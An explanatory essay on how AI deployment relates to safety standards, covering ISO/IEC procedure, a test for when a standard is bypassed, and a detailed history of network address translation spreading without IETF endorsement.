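# How AI deployment follows, bypasses or replaces safety standards written without it

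## Safety standards, the bodies that write them, and what counts as bypassing one

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or a shared way of doing something. Standards set, for example, the dimensions of a shipping container, the way two computers exchange messages, and the checks a manufacturer makes before selling a machine. Standards bodies write most of them by an agreed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover much of industry, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards of the internet. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a gatekeeper makes it compulsory.

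AI strains this system because companies put new AI systems into use within months, while the committees that write standards take years and often include few of those companies. Companies can then follow a standard, bypass it, or adopt another document in its place. The internet has a precedent in network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address and spread worldwide although the IETF withheld its endorsement. Whether AI deployment is bypassing standards in the same way depends a good deal on what counts as a standard and what counts as bypassing it.

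ISO and IEC define a standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study for which they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also recognise de facto standards, which are specifications that most of a market uses, even if no body has approved them. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its graphics chips, which at one point was almost indispensable for training advanced models.

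### From proposal to revision

Most standards bodies work through the same six stages, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. The ISO/IEC rulebook, the Directives (2026), describes the steps in detail. Each country has one national body, and the bodies that take an active part in a committee are its participating members.

A project begins as a proposal, on which the participating members vote for 12 weeks by default. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft. According to ISO, its members act as independent experts rather than national delegates. The committee has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft, and there may be several rounds of comment before the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without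 sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and a sustained objection does not amount to a veto.

All the national bodies then vote on the text over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final draft normally follows, with a six-week vote under the same thresholds and no further technical changes. The standard is then published.

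At their default lengths, these votes and consultations take a total of 38 weeks, not counting time for drafting or answering comments. Roberts and Ziosi report that whole projects take 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though they allow one extension of up to 12 months. A first edition comes up for review within five years. If the committee confirms it unchanged, the next review can be up to 12 years away.

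ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as 42001, went out as a final draft on 22 September 2023 and was published that December. Public comment in Britain had closed on 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub, about a month after ChatGPT was released. A complete draft therefore existed before chatbots were in mass use.

Under the Directives, if a project is likely to finish so late that the market will adopt an alternative, the committee must also cancel it or turn it into another kind of document. One such document is the Publicly Available Specification, which is meant for urgent needs and requires only an eight-week ballot and a simple majority. It lapses after six years unless the committee converts it. Roberts and Ziosi consider even the quick routes slow compared with the pace of AI development. They add that an outside organisation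 can use these routes to bring in its own text with less scrutiny.

### Kinds of standard

Interface standards make separate products work together. One AI example is the International Telecommunication Union's ITU-T Y.3176, which covers integrating AI into networks. Companies adopt interface standards with little prompting because a product that doesn't work with others is hard to sell. Roberts and Ziosi saw comparatively little demand for them in AI because models from different companies seldom need to work together. That argument becomes less convincing as companies connect models to outside tools.

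Product safety standards are meant to keep products from hurting people. For AI, Roberts and Ziosi cite ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. "TR" marks it as a Technical Report, which ISO/IEC rules forbid from containing requirements or recommendations. A deployer can therefore learn from the document but cannot breach it.

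Management-system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, govern how an organisation runs its work and largely leave it to decide the properties of its products. Test methods specify how to measure something. ISO's catalogue lists one for assessing how well machine-learning systems classify, and a successor under development extends to regression, clustering and recommendation. The successor's title does not mention open-ended text, which is what a chatbot produces.

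Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws a distinction that cuts across these kinds, between process-based standards, which require an organisation to carry out certain steps, and outcome-based standards, which set a level of performance. An auditor can easily confirm that a company carried out an impact assessment, but the company may have done it only as a formality. Outcome-based standards leave more freedom in how to comply, but they are harder to audit and easier to game. Schiff notes that ISO/IEC's reports on robustness and bias often don't set precise numerical thresholds. Without a threshold, an observer has little to measure practice against, which makes it harder to tell whether a standard has been bypassed.

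### Where a voluntary standard gets its force

Legislation is the strongest way to give a standard force, because a legislature can make a standard binding by citing it in a statute. The European Union's AI Act uses a softer method, under which a company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request) is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirements. Standards can also matter in court. Mueller and Yoo point out that an American firm facing a negligence claim may offer its adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though this evidence is not conclusive. A firm that falsely advertises adherence also risks a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

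Buyers can impose a standard by writing it into their contracts, and if a buyer is large enough, its whole supply chain will comply. Roberts and Ziosi attribute this effect in other industries to dominant "lead firms" that demand certification, meaning an outside auditor's confirmation that a supplier conforms to the standard. They doubt that it will work as well for AI, because models are sold in every sector and no single customer has that much influence. A model's certificate may also lose its value soon after it is issued, once the developer updates the model.

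Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a firm ignores a standard. Companies that control access to users can act faster. An app store can reject an app that breaks its rules, and a browser can warn visitors away from a website whose security certificate does not meet the browser maker's conditions. Neither needs a statute to enforce its conditions, because developers who refuse to comply lose users.

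Most of these forces are still weak for AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed experts who described low adoption of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of rival documents from consortia and government institutes.

### Two ways to write a standard without deployment practice

A committee can write a standard before the practice it covers exists. In the 1980s, ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks, Open Systems Interconnection, with the backing of many governments. According to Mueller and Yoo, it was over-engineered because its designers had to guess which functions networks would need. The IETF, whose motto was "rough consensus and running code", approved what people had already built and tried, and its protocols became the ones in general use. Legislators can also guess wrong. The first draft of the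 EU's AI Act assumed that each AI system would serve a single use, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT was released.

A standard's age can cause the same mismatch even when its writers did not lack foresight. American employers who screen applicants with AI still work under federal guidelines from 1978, which officials wrote for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* uses these guidelines as its main American example.

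A standard can also be written without the people who already do the work it covers. Roberts and Ziosi heard that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards bodies. Small firms, civil society groups and participants from poorer countries were also scarce. One interviewee said it takes over 18 months to become comfortable in the process, which is as long as the shortest projects last. Other large technology companies are very active, and some place experts on several national committees at once, which multiplies their influence where each country has one vote. Industry therefore does help write AI standards, but some deployers are over-represented and others have no seat.

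Standards written too early need a different remedy from standards written without deployers. Adding committee members would not have helped the network planners of the 1980s predict what people would want from networks in 1995. Even when a technology is mature, a standard that deployers had no part in writing may describe their practice badly from the day it is published.

### A test for bypass

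"Non-compliance" covers several situations, and the word "bypass" is best kept for one of them. A requirement is bypassed when it applied to a practice, or its writers meant it to, but widespread practice left it unmet and nothing else served its purpose. The writers' intent matters because a voluntary standard binds only those who adopt it, so ignoring one could otherwise never count as bypass.

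Suppose a standard for public agencies requires an official to read the file of anyone an AI system flags for benefit fraud, before the agency stops payment.

| Outcome | What happens | Reason for the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | Officials read each flagged file first | The requirement applies and practice meets it |
| Violation | One agency stops payments on unread files; the rest read them | The requirement applies and the breach is isolated |
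| Out of scope | An agency uses AI only to draft letters | The requirement never covered this use |
| Lawful postponement | Parliament moves the start date back and agencies wait | The duty does not apply yet |
| Substitution | Agencies skip the reading but keep paying until a tribunal has heard the case | Practice leaves the requirement unmet, but claimants have equivalent protection |
| Bypass | At most agencies an official approves the day's list with one click, and claimants have no other protection | The requirement applies, practice leaves it unmet, and its purpose fails |

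The EU's standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards under the AI Act, and the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties, according to Just Security. The delay has since become law, and the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028. A company that has not met these duties before they start is not bypassing them.

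Two of the boundaries are unclear. There is no fixed percentage at which a set of violations becomes a bypass, and the numbers are hard to get because no public dataset records who has adopted which standard. Whether something substitutes for a requirement depends on what the requirement was for, and deployers have a motive to describe that purpose narrowly. In the benefits example, an agency might claim that a second algorithm checking the first does the official's job. That depends on whether the requirement was meant to ensure accuracy or to have a person make the decision.

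A deployment can also pass this test despite doing great harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in an anti-fraud campaign that wrongly accused about 26,000 families claiming childcare benefits. According to Just Security, no published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so the authority had no standard to bypass on those two points, though it may well have broken other laws.

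### Do standards bodies suit advanced AI?

Roberts and Ziosi propose that the traditional bodies keep to "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems that a committee can address through high-level requirements on process and management. Newer organisations, possibly industry consortia or the government AI safety institutes, would write the detailed specifications, such as how to test a frontier model for a given danger. They consider replacing the old bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, but reject it because the incentives differ. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work. A standard that protects third parties from harm brings its adopter costs and often no sales, so companies need a push to adopt it, which ISO's links to governments and certifiers can provide. Their evidence comes from interviews about one problem, fairness in language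 models, on which people disagree about values as well as technique. One interviewee said that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for hiring disparities would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Committees might find it easier to agree on a subject such as protecting model files from theft.

Mueller and Yoo are more confident in private standards. They concede that these are "second-best" but argue that government regulation is worse once you count its own faults. Firms and users can choose among competing standards, and participants can leave a slow body for a better one, whereas a regulator's mistakes bind everyone until someone amends the rule. In the 1990s, for example, Tim Berners-Lee and other early web developers lost patience with the IETF and left to found the World Wide Web Consortium.

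Most of their success stories, however, concern interfaces, where adopting a standard pays for itself. They acknowledge that a standard against algorithmic bias may not raise a company's profits in the short term, so they rely on outside pressure, above all the threat that government will step in if private standards are weak. This is the weakest part of their argument, because American hostility to the administrative state, which they cite as a reason to prefer governance that costs government little, also makes that threat less believable.

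A Just Security article argues that when a law relies on technical specifications nobody has supplied, the company closest to the system decides for itself what "accurate" or "overseen by humans" requires. The company documents its choice, and that document becomes the working meaning of the law. The article proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The mechanism is plausible, but its last step is a forecast that courts will refer back to what providers wrote, and the article cites no judgment in which a court has done so.

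If the account is right, it complicates the test for bypass. The legal duty applies, but nobody outside the company can tell whether practice meets it, so the second question has no independent answer. The account also bears on the Oxford proposal, in which Roberts and Ziosi make a good case that slow committees should not write detailed model tests. But the organisations that would take over the work include the Frontier Model Forum, an alliance of the leading AI developers. If a committee leaves a requirement general and such an alliance fills in the detail, the companies will again be writing the standard they are judged by, unless a regulator has the expertise and authority to reject what they propose.

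## How network address translation spread without the standards body's endorsement

Internet engineers were discussing network address translation (NAT) in 1991, when they began to plan for a shortage of addresses. The IETF put its main effort into IPv6, a new protocol with longer addresses, and for years set no requirements for how a NAT box should behave. Manufacturers sold the boxes anyway, and by 2005 they were almost everywhere. Supporters and opponents both published their reasons, so the case for deployment and its drawbacks are both documented.

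### The address shortage and the IETF's two answers

Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) gives each device a 32-bit address, written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 138.76.28.4. There are 2³² possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. In the original design every address was unique and reachable from anywhere, so any device could send a packet (a small, self-contained block of data) directly to any other.

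Thirty-two people met for three days in 1991 to discuss how growth was straining this design. *Towards the Future Internet Architecture* (Clark, Chapin and colleagues, 1991) reports that the group expected the internet to run out of some classes of address, and eventually of 32-bit addresses altogether. They saw three reasonable formats for a replacement. Two lengthened the address, probably to 64 bits, which meant new software on every device. The third, which is NAT in outline, kept 32 bits but made an address unique only within its own region, and gateways at the boundary would rewrite the address on each packet that crossed. The group credited this scheme to Van Jacobson, pointed to work on it by Paul Tsuchiya, and noted that devices could keep their existing software.

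The most urgent problem was how registries allocated addresses. Gross and Almquist (1992) explained the problem in *IESG Deliberations on Routing and Addressing*, on behalf of the group that steers the IETF. Organisations received addresses in blocks of a few fixed sizes. A Class C block had room for 253 devices, and the next size up, Class B, for about 65,000. Many organisations needed something in between, so they took a Class B block and left most of it unused. At the 1992 rate, registries would assign the last Class B block within two years. They could have given each organisation several Class C blocks instead, but every extra block lengthened the list of destinations that routers had to store, and most high-end routers of the time could hold only about 16,000 entries.

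The IETF's short-term answer was Classless Inter-Domain Routing (CIDR), which let registries give out address blocks of intermediate sizes and let routers treat a group of neighbouring blocks as a single entry. CIDR required no change to users' devices, but it only slowed the rate at which addresses were used up. The long-term answer was a new protocol with 128-bit addresses, which became IPv6. *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) set out this choice. Around the same time, an IETF working group projected that unallocated IPv4 addresses would last another 6 to 12 years. Most engineers thought this was long enough for IPv6 to reach the whole internet.

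### One packet through a NAT box

*Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives the example of an office that numbers its computers from 10.0.0.1 upwards. These are private addresses, which any network may use internally because they mean nothing outside it. The office's only public address, 138.76.28.4, belongs to the NAT box on its outside line. A computer at 10.0.0.10 tries to log in to a server at 138.76.29.7.

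When several computers share an address, NAT boxes tell their traffic apart by port number, a 16-bit number that computers already used to keep their own connections separate. For example, an office computer might use port 3017 to connect to a server that accepts logins on port 23.

| Stage | Source | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packet leaves the computer | 10.0.0.10, port 3017 | 138.76.29.7, port 23 |
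| Packet leaves the NAT box | 138.76.28.4, port 1024 | 138.76.29.7, port 23 |
| Reply reaches the NAT box | 138.76.29.7, port 23 | 138.76.28.4, port 1024 |
| Reply reaches the computer | 138.76.29.7, port 23 | 10.0.0.10, port 3017 |

When the outgoing packet arrives, the box replaces the private address with its own public one and the port with an unused port, here 1024. It records in a table that outside port 1024 stands for port 3017 on 10.0.0.10. It also corrects the packet's checksums, which receivers use to detect damage, because they depend partly on the addresses. The server receives what looks like an ordinary request from 138.76.28.4 and replies to that address. The box looks up port 1024 in its table, restores the private address and port, and passes the reply on. If a second office computer also uses port 3017, the box gives it a different outside port, say 1025, to keep the replies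 separate.

Table entries cannot last indefinitely, because one address has only about 65,000 ports. *Everything you never knew about NATs and wish you hadn't asked*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, describes how boxes clear them. A box can delete an entry when it detects the signal that closes a connection, but many applications don't send one, and a laptop that goes to sleep may not either. Boxes therefore also delete entries that have been idle for some time, and each manufacturer chooses how long. If the computer was still waiting for an answer, the connection breaks, because the table no longer has an entry for port 1024 and the box drops the packet when it arrives there.

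An incoming call fails for the same reason. Suppose someone at 138.76.29.7 wants to make an internet phone call to the computer at 10.0.0.10, which has not contacted them. They can't reach it at that address, because thousands of other networks use the same one and public routers have no route to it. They can send a packet to 138.76.28.4, but no outgoing packet has created a table entry linking the call to one of the office's computers. The call would work if the person in the office placed it. If both people are behind NAT boxes, neither can simply call the other.

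The owner can fix this by manually adding a permanent entry that directs a given port to a given machine, which is good enough for an office with one web server. However, each port can point to only one machine, and someone has to know in advance that the entry will be needed.

### How the boxes spread

Egevang and Francis (1994) published the design as RFC 1631, *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*. (The IETF publishes its standards as numbered RFCs, or Requests for Comments, but many RFCs are not standards.) Francis was the engineer whose work the 1991 meeting had cited under his former name, Tsuchiya. They wrote that NAT "may be a good short term solution", mainly because a site could install it without changes to other routers or to any computer. They considered it inappropriate for the long term, and possibly even for the short term, and thought that only experiment would show whether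 it was suitable. Two implementations existed at the time, an experimental one in public-domain software and one in a commercial router.

The engineers who proposed NAT acknowledged its drawbacks. It would work best if few of a network's devices communicated with the outside at once. It hid the identity of devices, which made abuse harder to trace. It also broke applications that put an address inside their data. For example, the File Transfer Protocol sends addresses as text. If a NAT box replaces 10.18.177.42 with 193.45.228.137, the text grows from 12 characters to 14, and the box has to correct the numbering of everything that follows in the connection. If the user encrypts the connection, the box can't find the address at all.

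The RFC had "Informational" status and stated that it did not specify an internet standard, but manufacturers didn't need one. A company with a NAT box could use up to 16 million private addresses without asking anyone, and could change its internet provider without renumbering its machines. According to *In Defence of NATs* (Huston, 2017), internet providers took up the idea in the 1990s because it let them keep giving each customer one address even as households acquired several computers. Customers ran the boxes, so they conserved addresses on the providers' behalf.

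The IETF set up a working group on NAT. Its charter, in the IETF's *Concluded WG Network Address Translators (nat)*, described NAT as increasingly common. The RFCs listed for the group, dated 1999 to 2001, are all Informational or Experimental. The charter for an exploratory meeting, *Avoidance of Address Translation in Networks*, presented NAT as something to use until IPv6 was ready. The IETF described NAT and warned about it but gave manufacturers no common behaviour to implement, so they made their own choices on matters such as timeouts. Application developers had to cope with all of them. In 2005 the charter for the IETF's *Behavior Engineering for Hindrance Avoidance (behave)*, a group formed to deal with this variety, described the deployment of NAT as near-universal. Agreed requirements for NAT behaviour began to appear in 2007.

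### Was NAT an outsider's hack?

Some network operators objected early on to the idea that NAT was a victory of outsiders over a committee. In a 2001 argument on an operators' mailing list, Adam McKenna called NAT a documented standard that the IETF had brought about to conserve addresses. He rejected the idea that dial-up customers had created it to get back at providers who charged for extra addresses.

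In *Re: Where NAT disenfranchises the end-user*, Slemko (2001) partly agreed with McKenna. He recalled that by 1994 or earlier, people with a login account on a shared computer were using a program called TIA to reach the internet through that computer's address. TIA was essentially an unusual form of NAT, and a few universities recommended it because it saved addresses. Home users' demand for NAT did not grow much until after companies had adopted it. Slemko added that people may deploy something for very different reasons than those who introduced it.

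McKenna was right that the design came from the IETF's own community. Engineers at the centre of the internet's development listed it in 1991, it appeared in the RFC series in 1994, and the IETF reserved the private addresses that NAT boxes use. But he was wrong to call it a standard. The IETF withheld its endorsement, and the document he had in mind states that it is not a standard.

It's hard to say whether endorsement would have changed much. In *Re: ideas getting shot down* (2007), an exchange on the IETF's own mailing list, one participant wrote that NAT would have happened "IETF or no". The reply, signed Keith, accepted that NAT would have existed but doubted that it would necessarily have spread so widely in the same form. Keith's view seems more plausible. Some form of NAT was very likely because addresses were short and NAT devices were easy to install, but its form was less certain,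 and a standards body could have influenced that.

### The architectural objections

Hain (2000), in *Architectural Implications of NAT*, gathered the arguments against NAT when its use was "becoming widespread". His main objection was that NAT violates the end-to-end model, in which the devices at the two ends control a connection and the network between them only moves packets. The network in this model keeps no record of individual connections, so traffic can take another path if a router fails, and the router can resume forwarding when it recovers. A NAT box keeps a table of connections, and if it fails it may lose the table, which breaks every connection through it.

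Hain also argued that NAT would hold back security. IPsec, a set of methods for authenticating and encrypting packets, can authenticate a packet's addresses so that the receiver detects any change to them. A NAT box routinely changes those addresses, so the receiver rejects the packet as if someone had tampered with it. Owners might also mistake the box for a firewall because it blocks uninvited traffic, although nobody designed it with a security policy in mind.

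Some faults were hard to notice. In one of Hain's examples, a computer finishes with a web server and the box gives the public address it was using to a second computer. The second computer happens to use the same port to contact the same server. The server is still holding the details of the old connection, as the protocol requires, and it refuses the new one for four minutes. By the time the user gets through to a helpdesk, the connection works again and the staff record the problem as solved. Hain expected many such failures to show up only after very large-scale use.

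He conceded that NAT spared sites the cost of renumbering and the trouble of justifying each request for addresses, and that it had certainly prolonged the life of IPv4. He still called it a "technological diversion" from IPv6, because it relieved the pressure to change and drew engineers' attention away.

Several of these objections proved sound. Internet telephony and file-sharing programs had to develop their own ways through NAT boxes. IPsec and the main protocol for setting up internet calls were designed on the assumption that addresses were unique, which was no longer true by the time they were finished. Educated Guesswork adds that a new transport protocol, which carries data between applications, now has to run on top of an old one because NAT boxes don't handle packets they don't recognise. When Google first introduced one such protocol, QUIC, about 95% of connections succeeded,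 so applications needed a fallback for the rest. Hain had warned that NAT would slow innovation, and to some extent it did, but internet calls, file sharing and QUIC all reached wide use.

NAT meets the previous section's test for bypass in some uses but not in others. The original design called for every address to be unique and reachable, and the widespread use of NAT left that unmet. Browsing and email lost little, because users' machines start the connection and the servers have public addresses, so NAT comes close to substitution there. For incoming calls, and for security that depends on unchanged addresses, nothing served the same purpose until developers built workarounds, so NAT did bypass the design in those uses. However, end-to-end reachability was an architectural principle and never a numbered requirement with a compliance test, which left more room to argue about whether NAT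 broke it.

### Why the IETF held back

Lixia Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has served on the board overseeing the internet's architecture, later asked how the IETF had missed the chance to standardise NAT. She gave a three-part answer as her personal view.

Opponents of standardising network address translation underestimated how long IPv6 would take. They expected it to be ready within a few years and deployed quickly. The IPv6 working group started in 1994 and finished its protocol work in 2007, and even then Zhang knew of no commercial site that relied mainly on IPv6. Meanwhile, the internet kept growing, and its new users needed addresses.

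Many engineers also treated end-to-end reachability as an absolute rule. Zhang regards architectural principles as guidelines for solving problems, with room for trade-offs. Treating the principle as absolute ruled NAT out, so NAT's opponents looked mainly at its drawbacks and made little effort to reduce them. The 2007 mailing-list exchange partly supports her. Keith complained that people on both sides cited the principle like a religious tenet without revisiting the reasoning behind it. But he remembered more unease and uncertainty than conviction, and said that very little analysis had been done. If he is right, the IETF may have lacked a considered position on NAT for much of this time, which is a different failing from holding too firmly to a principle.

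Finally, a single site could install NAT without coordinating with anyone, so there seemed to be nothing to standardise. Zhang thinks this reasoning overlooked the effect on everyone who communicated with that site, since their software had to work with whatever the NAT box did.

According to Educated Guesswork, many in the IETF were also reluctant to standardize NAT because they feared a standard would encourage its use and delay IPv6. The fear was reasonable, since Hain too believed that NAT was reducing the pressure to change. But withholding a standard could help IPv6 only if it slowed the spread of NAT, and there is little sign that it did. NAT became widespread, IPv6 adoption was slow, and NAT boxes behaved in many different ways. Endorsement might have delayed IPv6 further, though nobody can measure by how much, but the inconsistent behavior caused real problems. The reluctance was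 still evident in 2012, when the IETF reserved another block of addresses that providers could use for large-scale NAT and attached a statement that it remained committed to IPv6.

### Huston's defence of NAT

Geoff Huston, of the address registry for Asia and the Pacific (APNIC), disputes that NAT was an aberration and gives an economic explanation for its success. A site that pays for NAT gets the benefit immediately, whereas one that installs IPv6 still has to run IPv4 as well, because most of the internet does, so in the short term IPv6 adds a cost and removes none. The registries' central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, which planners in the 1990s had expected to push everyone to IPv6. But in early 2017 at least 90% of devices still used IPv4 alone, and Huston thought that many operators were asking how far they could go with NAT.

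He answers the architectural objection by arguing that little was left to protect. The simple network that only moves packets had been "a myth for decades", he writes, because operators had filled their networks with equipment that inspects and alters traffic. He also sees an advantage in how NAT changed addresses. IPv4 used an address as both a device's identity and its location, which suited computers fixed in a machine room but suits phones badly. Behind NAT, an address lasts only as long as a connection, and applications rely on names instead. A longer version of the essay, APNIC's *In defence of NATs* (2017), also credits NAT with a market benefit. Telephone companies had long controlled what customers could attach to their lines, but a NAT box let a household connect whatever it liked while still looking like a single device to its provider.

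Huston is less persuasive on the number of addresses. He estimates that NAT lets some 15 billion devices share 2 billion active addresses, or about 8 devices per address, which is equivalent to extending IPv4's 32-bit addresses to 35 bits. If every port were in use, the 16-bit port number would bring the total to 48 bits. He then reduces IPv6 from 128 bits to an effective 56, because the usual way of dividing its addresses leaves much of the space empty, and concludes that the two may not be so different. But the 48-bit figure counts pairs of address and port, and a single phone can use dozens of those at once. The IPv6 figure leaves out the 64 bits that identify devices within a network, so it is closer to a count of networks, each with room for a great many devices.

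Huston's economic account explains the spread of NAT very well, but it is incomplete as a defence of NAT. He observes that users and their applications seem to work perfectly well behind NAT. By 2017 this was broadly true, partly because the developers of telephony, games and file-sharing software had spent years making their products work with NAT devices that other people had chosen. Users' satisfaction isn't good evidence that NAT was harmless, because much of the burden fell on developers.

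### A simple adoption rule

The difference between NAT and IPv6 can be put as a rule. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. A site adopts a technology when

b + v·n > c

where b is the benefit the site gets on its own, v is the benefit it would get if everyone else had adopted, n is the share of others who have, and c is the cost.

A technology like NAT might have b = 10, v = 0 and c = 2. The left side is then 10 whatever other sites do, so a site adopts immediately. A technology like IPv6 might have b = 0, v = 10 and c = 4. The condition becomes 10n > 4, so a site waits until more than 40% of the others have adopted. If every site has these numbers, adoption stays at zero, even though each site would be better off by 6 if they all adopted together.

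The rule also shows how NAT could delay IPv6. A site with NAT has already solved its most pressing problem, so it gains less from IPv6. If v falls from 10 to 5, the site waits until 80% of the others have adopted IPv6, and if v falls to 4 or below, it never adopts.

The rule leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose a NAT box harms software developers and other outsiders by 9 in total. The owner still gains 10 − 2 = 8 and installs it, while everyone together loses 1. The rule also leaves out time. Zhang points out that the gains from NAT came on the first day and the drawbacks emerged slowly, so early adopters weighed b against c before they could see an important drawback.

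Real sites also differ. Some benefit from IPv6 even if no other site adopts it, as did one provider that moved to IPv6 after using up its largest block of private addresses. A few such sites can raise the share of adopters enough to bring in the next group, so a technology that looks stuck for the average site may still spread. The overall share can also mislead, because what matters to a site is whether the networks it communicates with have adopted IPv6.

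The rule has no term for endorsement by a standards body, so endorsement can matter only by changing one of the existing terms. For example, if buyers insist on an approved product, b rises. Endorsing NAT would have changed the owner's calculation very little, but it could have reduced the harm to outsiders by giving developers one kind of NAT device to deal with instead of many.

Safety standards usually start from a worse position than either NAT or IPv6. The weak incentive that Roberts and Ziosi described means a small b in the rule, and v may also be small, since a company gains little when its competitors become safer. Outside pressure then has to raise b or leave companies worse off if they refuse.

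## How standards bodies respond once practice has moved on

The IETF wrote rules for NAT boxes 13 years after RFC 1631 described the design. By then people had already bought the boxes, so the rules had to work with them. Engineers faced similar problems with Wi-Fi encryption, HTML and encrypted web connections. The outcomes differed, in large part because of who had to pay for the change.

### Late repair: requirements for NAT boxes

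Internet calls and online games meant the issue had to be addressed. They mostly use the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which has no closing signal to show when a NAT box can delete a table entry. Manufacturers had to guess how long to keep entries, and APNIC Labs' *An Opinion in Defence of NATs* notes that their guesses differed.

*Network Address Translation (NAT) Behavioral Requirements for Unicast UDP* (Audet and Jennings, 2007) sets out 14 requirements. Many of the major manufacturers had told the IETF that they would prefer to sell predictable NATs that did little harm to applications, but were unsure how to build them. At least some of the inconsistency in NAT behavior therefore came from a lack of guidance.

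Some of the requirements are simple. A box must keep an idle UDP entry for at least two minutes, and preferably five. It must support "hairpinning", which lets two computers behind the same box reach each other through their public address. It must always behave the same way. Some boxes kept a computer's own port number when they could but switched to another method when a second computer needed the same port, so an application could work for one person in a house and fail for the next.

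The most important requirement is that a box use "endpoint-independent mapping", meaning that traffic from one port on one computer always leaves through the same outside port, whatever its destination. This matters, for example, in a phone call between two homes.

### Why some calls need a relay

Ana and Ben are behind different NAT boxes and want to talk directly. To find the outside port its box has assigned, each computer sends a packet to a public server, which replies with the address and port the packet came from. This method is called STUN. A calling service then gives Ana and Ben each other's details, and both computers start sending. Each outgoing packet should open the sender's box to the other person's packets.

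Suppose Ana's box follows the mapping rule and always uses port 1024 for her call. It admits a packet only if she has already sent something to the address and port the packet came from. Ben's box applies the same test to incoming packets, but it assigns a new outside port for each destination.

| Packet | Leaves from | Sent to | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana asks the server | Ana's box, port 1024 | STUN server | The server reports port 1024 |
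| Ben asks the server | Ben's box, port 2001 | STUN server | The server reports port 2001 |
| Ana calls Ben | Ana's box, port 1024 | Ben's box, port 2001 | Ben's box drops the packet, because only the server may use port 2001 |
| Ben calls Ana | Ben's box, port 2002 | Ana's box, port 1024 | Ana's box drops the packet, because she has sent nothing to port 2002 |

STUN correctly gave Ana port 2001, but Ben used that port to talk to the server. His port for talking to her did not exist until he called. His packet carried the new port number, but her box discarded the packet before her computer could read it.

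Ben's packet would have got through if his box had used port 2001 for everyone, or if Ana's box had checked only the address and ignored the port. In the second case, her computer would have replied to port 2002, and Ben's box would have admitted the reply. Audet and Jennings warn that breaking the mapping rule forces the use of a relay, but they also describe this second case, where no relay is needed. Their warning is therefore a simplification, because the need for a relay depends on the box at the other end.

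With these two boxes, though, the call does need a relay. Under a method called TURN, Ana's computer contacts a public server, which gives her one of its own ports. Ben sends his packets there and the server forwards them. Both computers opened their connections from the inside, so both boxes admit the traffic. But someone has to pay for a server that carries the whole call, and a distant server adds delay.

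Applications can't tell in advance what boxes they will meet, so a procedure called ICE finds a connection by trial. Each computer lists every address where it might be reached, including its private address, the one STUN reported and one on a relay. The two sides exchange lists, test the combinations and choose the best one that works, with the relay as a last resort. The IETF published the first version of STUN in 2003 but did not publish TURN and ICE as finished RFCs until 2010.

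Resistance within the IETF, from both opponents and supporters of NAT, accounts for some of the delay. In a mailing-list exchange about that period, Peter Gutmann recalled people hoping that IPsec would become so popular that its incompatibility with NAT would drive NAT out. Huitema (2022) replied that he had needed about 19 drafts to get Teredo, another traversal method, through the process. But the argument he remembered came from some supporters of NAT, who valued it as a firewall and did not want anyone to open a way through it, even for video calls.

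IPsec had to adapt to network address translation (NAT). Under specifications from 2005, the two computers compare fingerprints of their addresses and ports as they appear at each end. If these differ, there is a NAT box on the path, and the computers wrap their encrypted packets inside ordinary UDP packets. The box can then rewrite the outer address without damaging anything IPsec checks. The IPsec mode that authenticates the outer address still doesn't work through NAT.

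### What the repair left, and how far IPv6 has got

*Updates to NAT Behavioral Requirements* (Penno, 2016) clarified the rules nine years later, and a separate RFC covers the large NAT systems that internet providers run. Support is still uneven. Daryll Swer, a network consultant writing on APNIC's blog in 2025, reported that many networks leave hairpinning switched off, so a call between two devices a few metres apart may travel through a distant relay. One manufacturer, MikroTik, supported endpoint-independent mapping for UDP only. A reader reasonably asked whether the mapping rule still matters much now that so many applications rely on central servers, but NAT may be part of the reason they do. Swer thinks unreliable direct connections pushed developers towards those servers.

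The traversal methods did better than the requirements for NAT boxes because application developers could adopt them without waiting for manufacturers. They don't work for every connection. According to Engadget's *The internet needs IPv6 and so does your home network*, the research consortium CableLabs tested applications behind providers' NAT systems in 2013. Web browsing and Netflix worked, but direct Xbox connections failed when both players shared a public address, the situation hairpinning is meant for.

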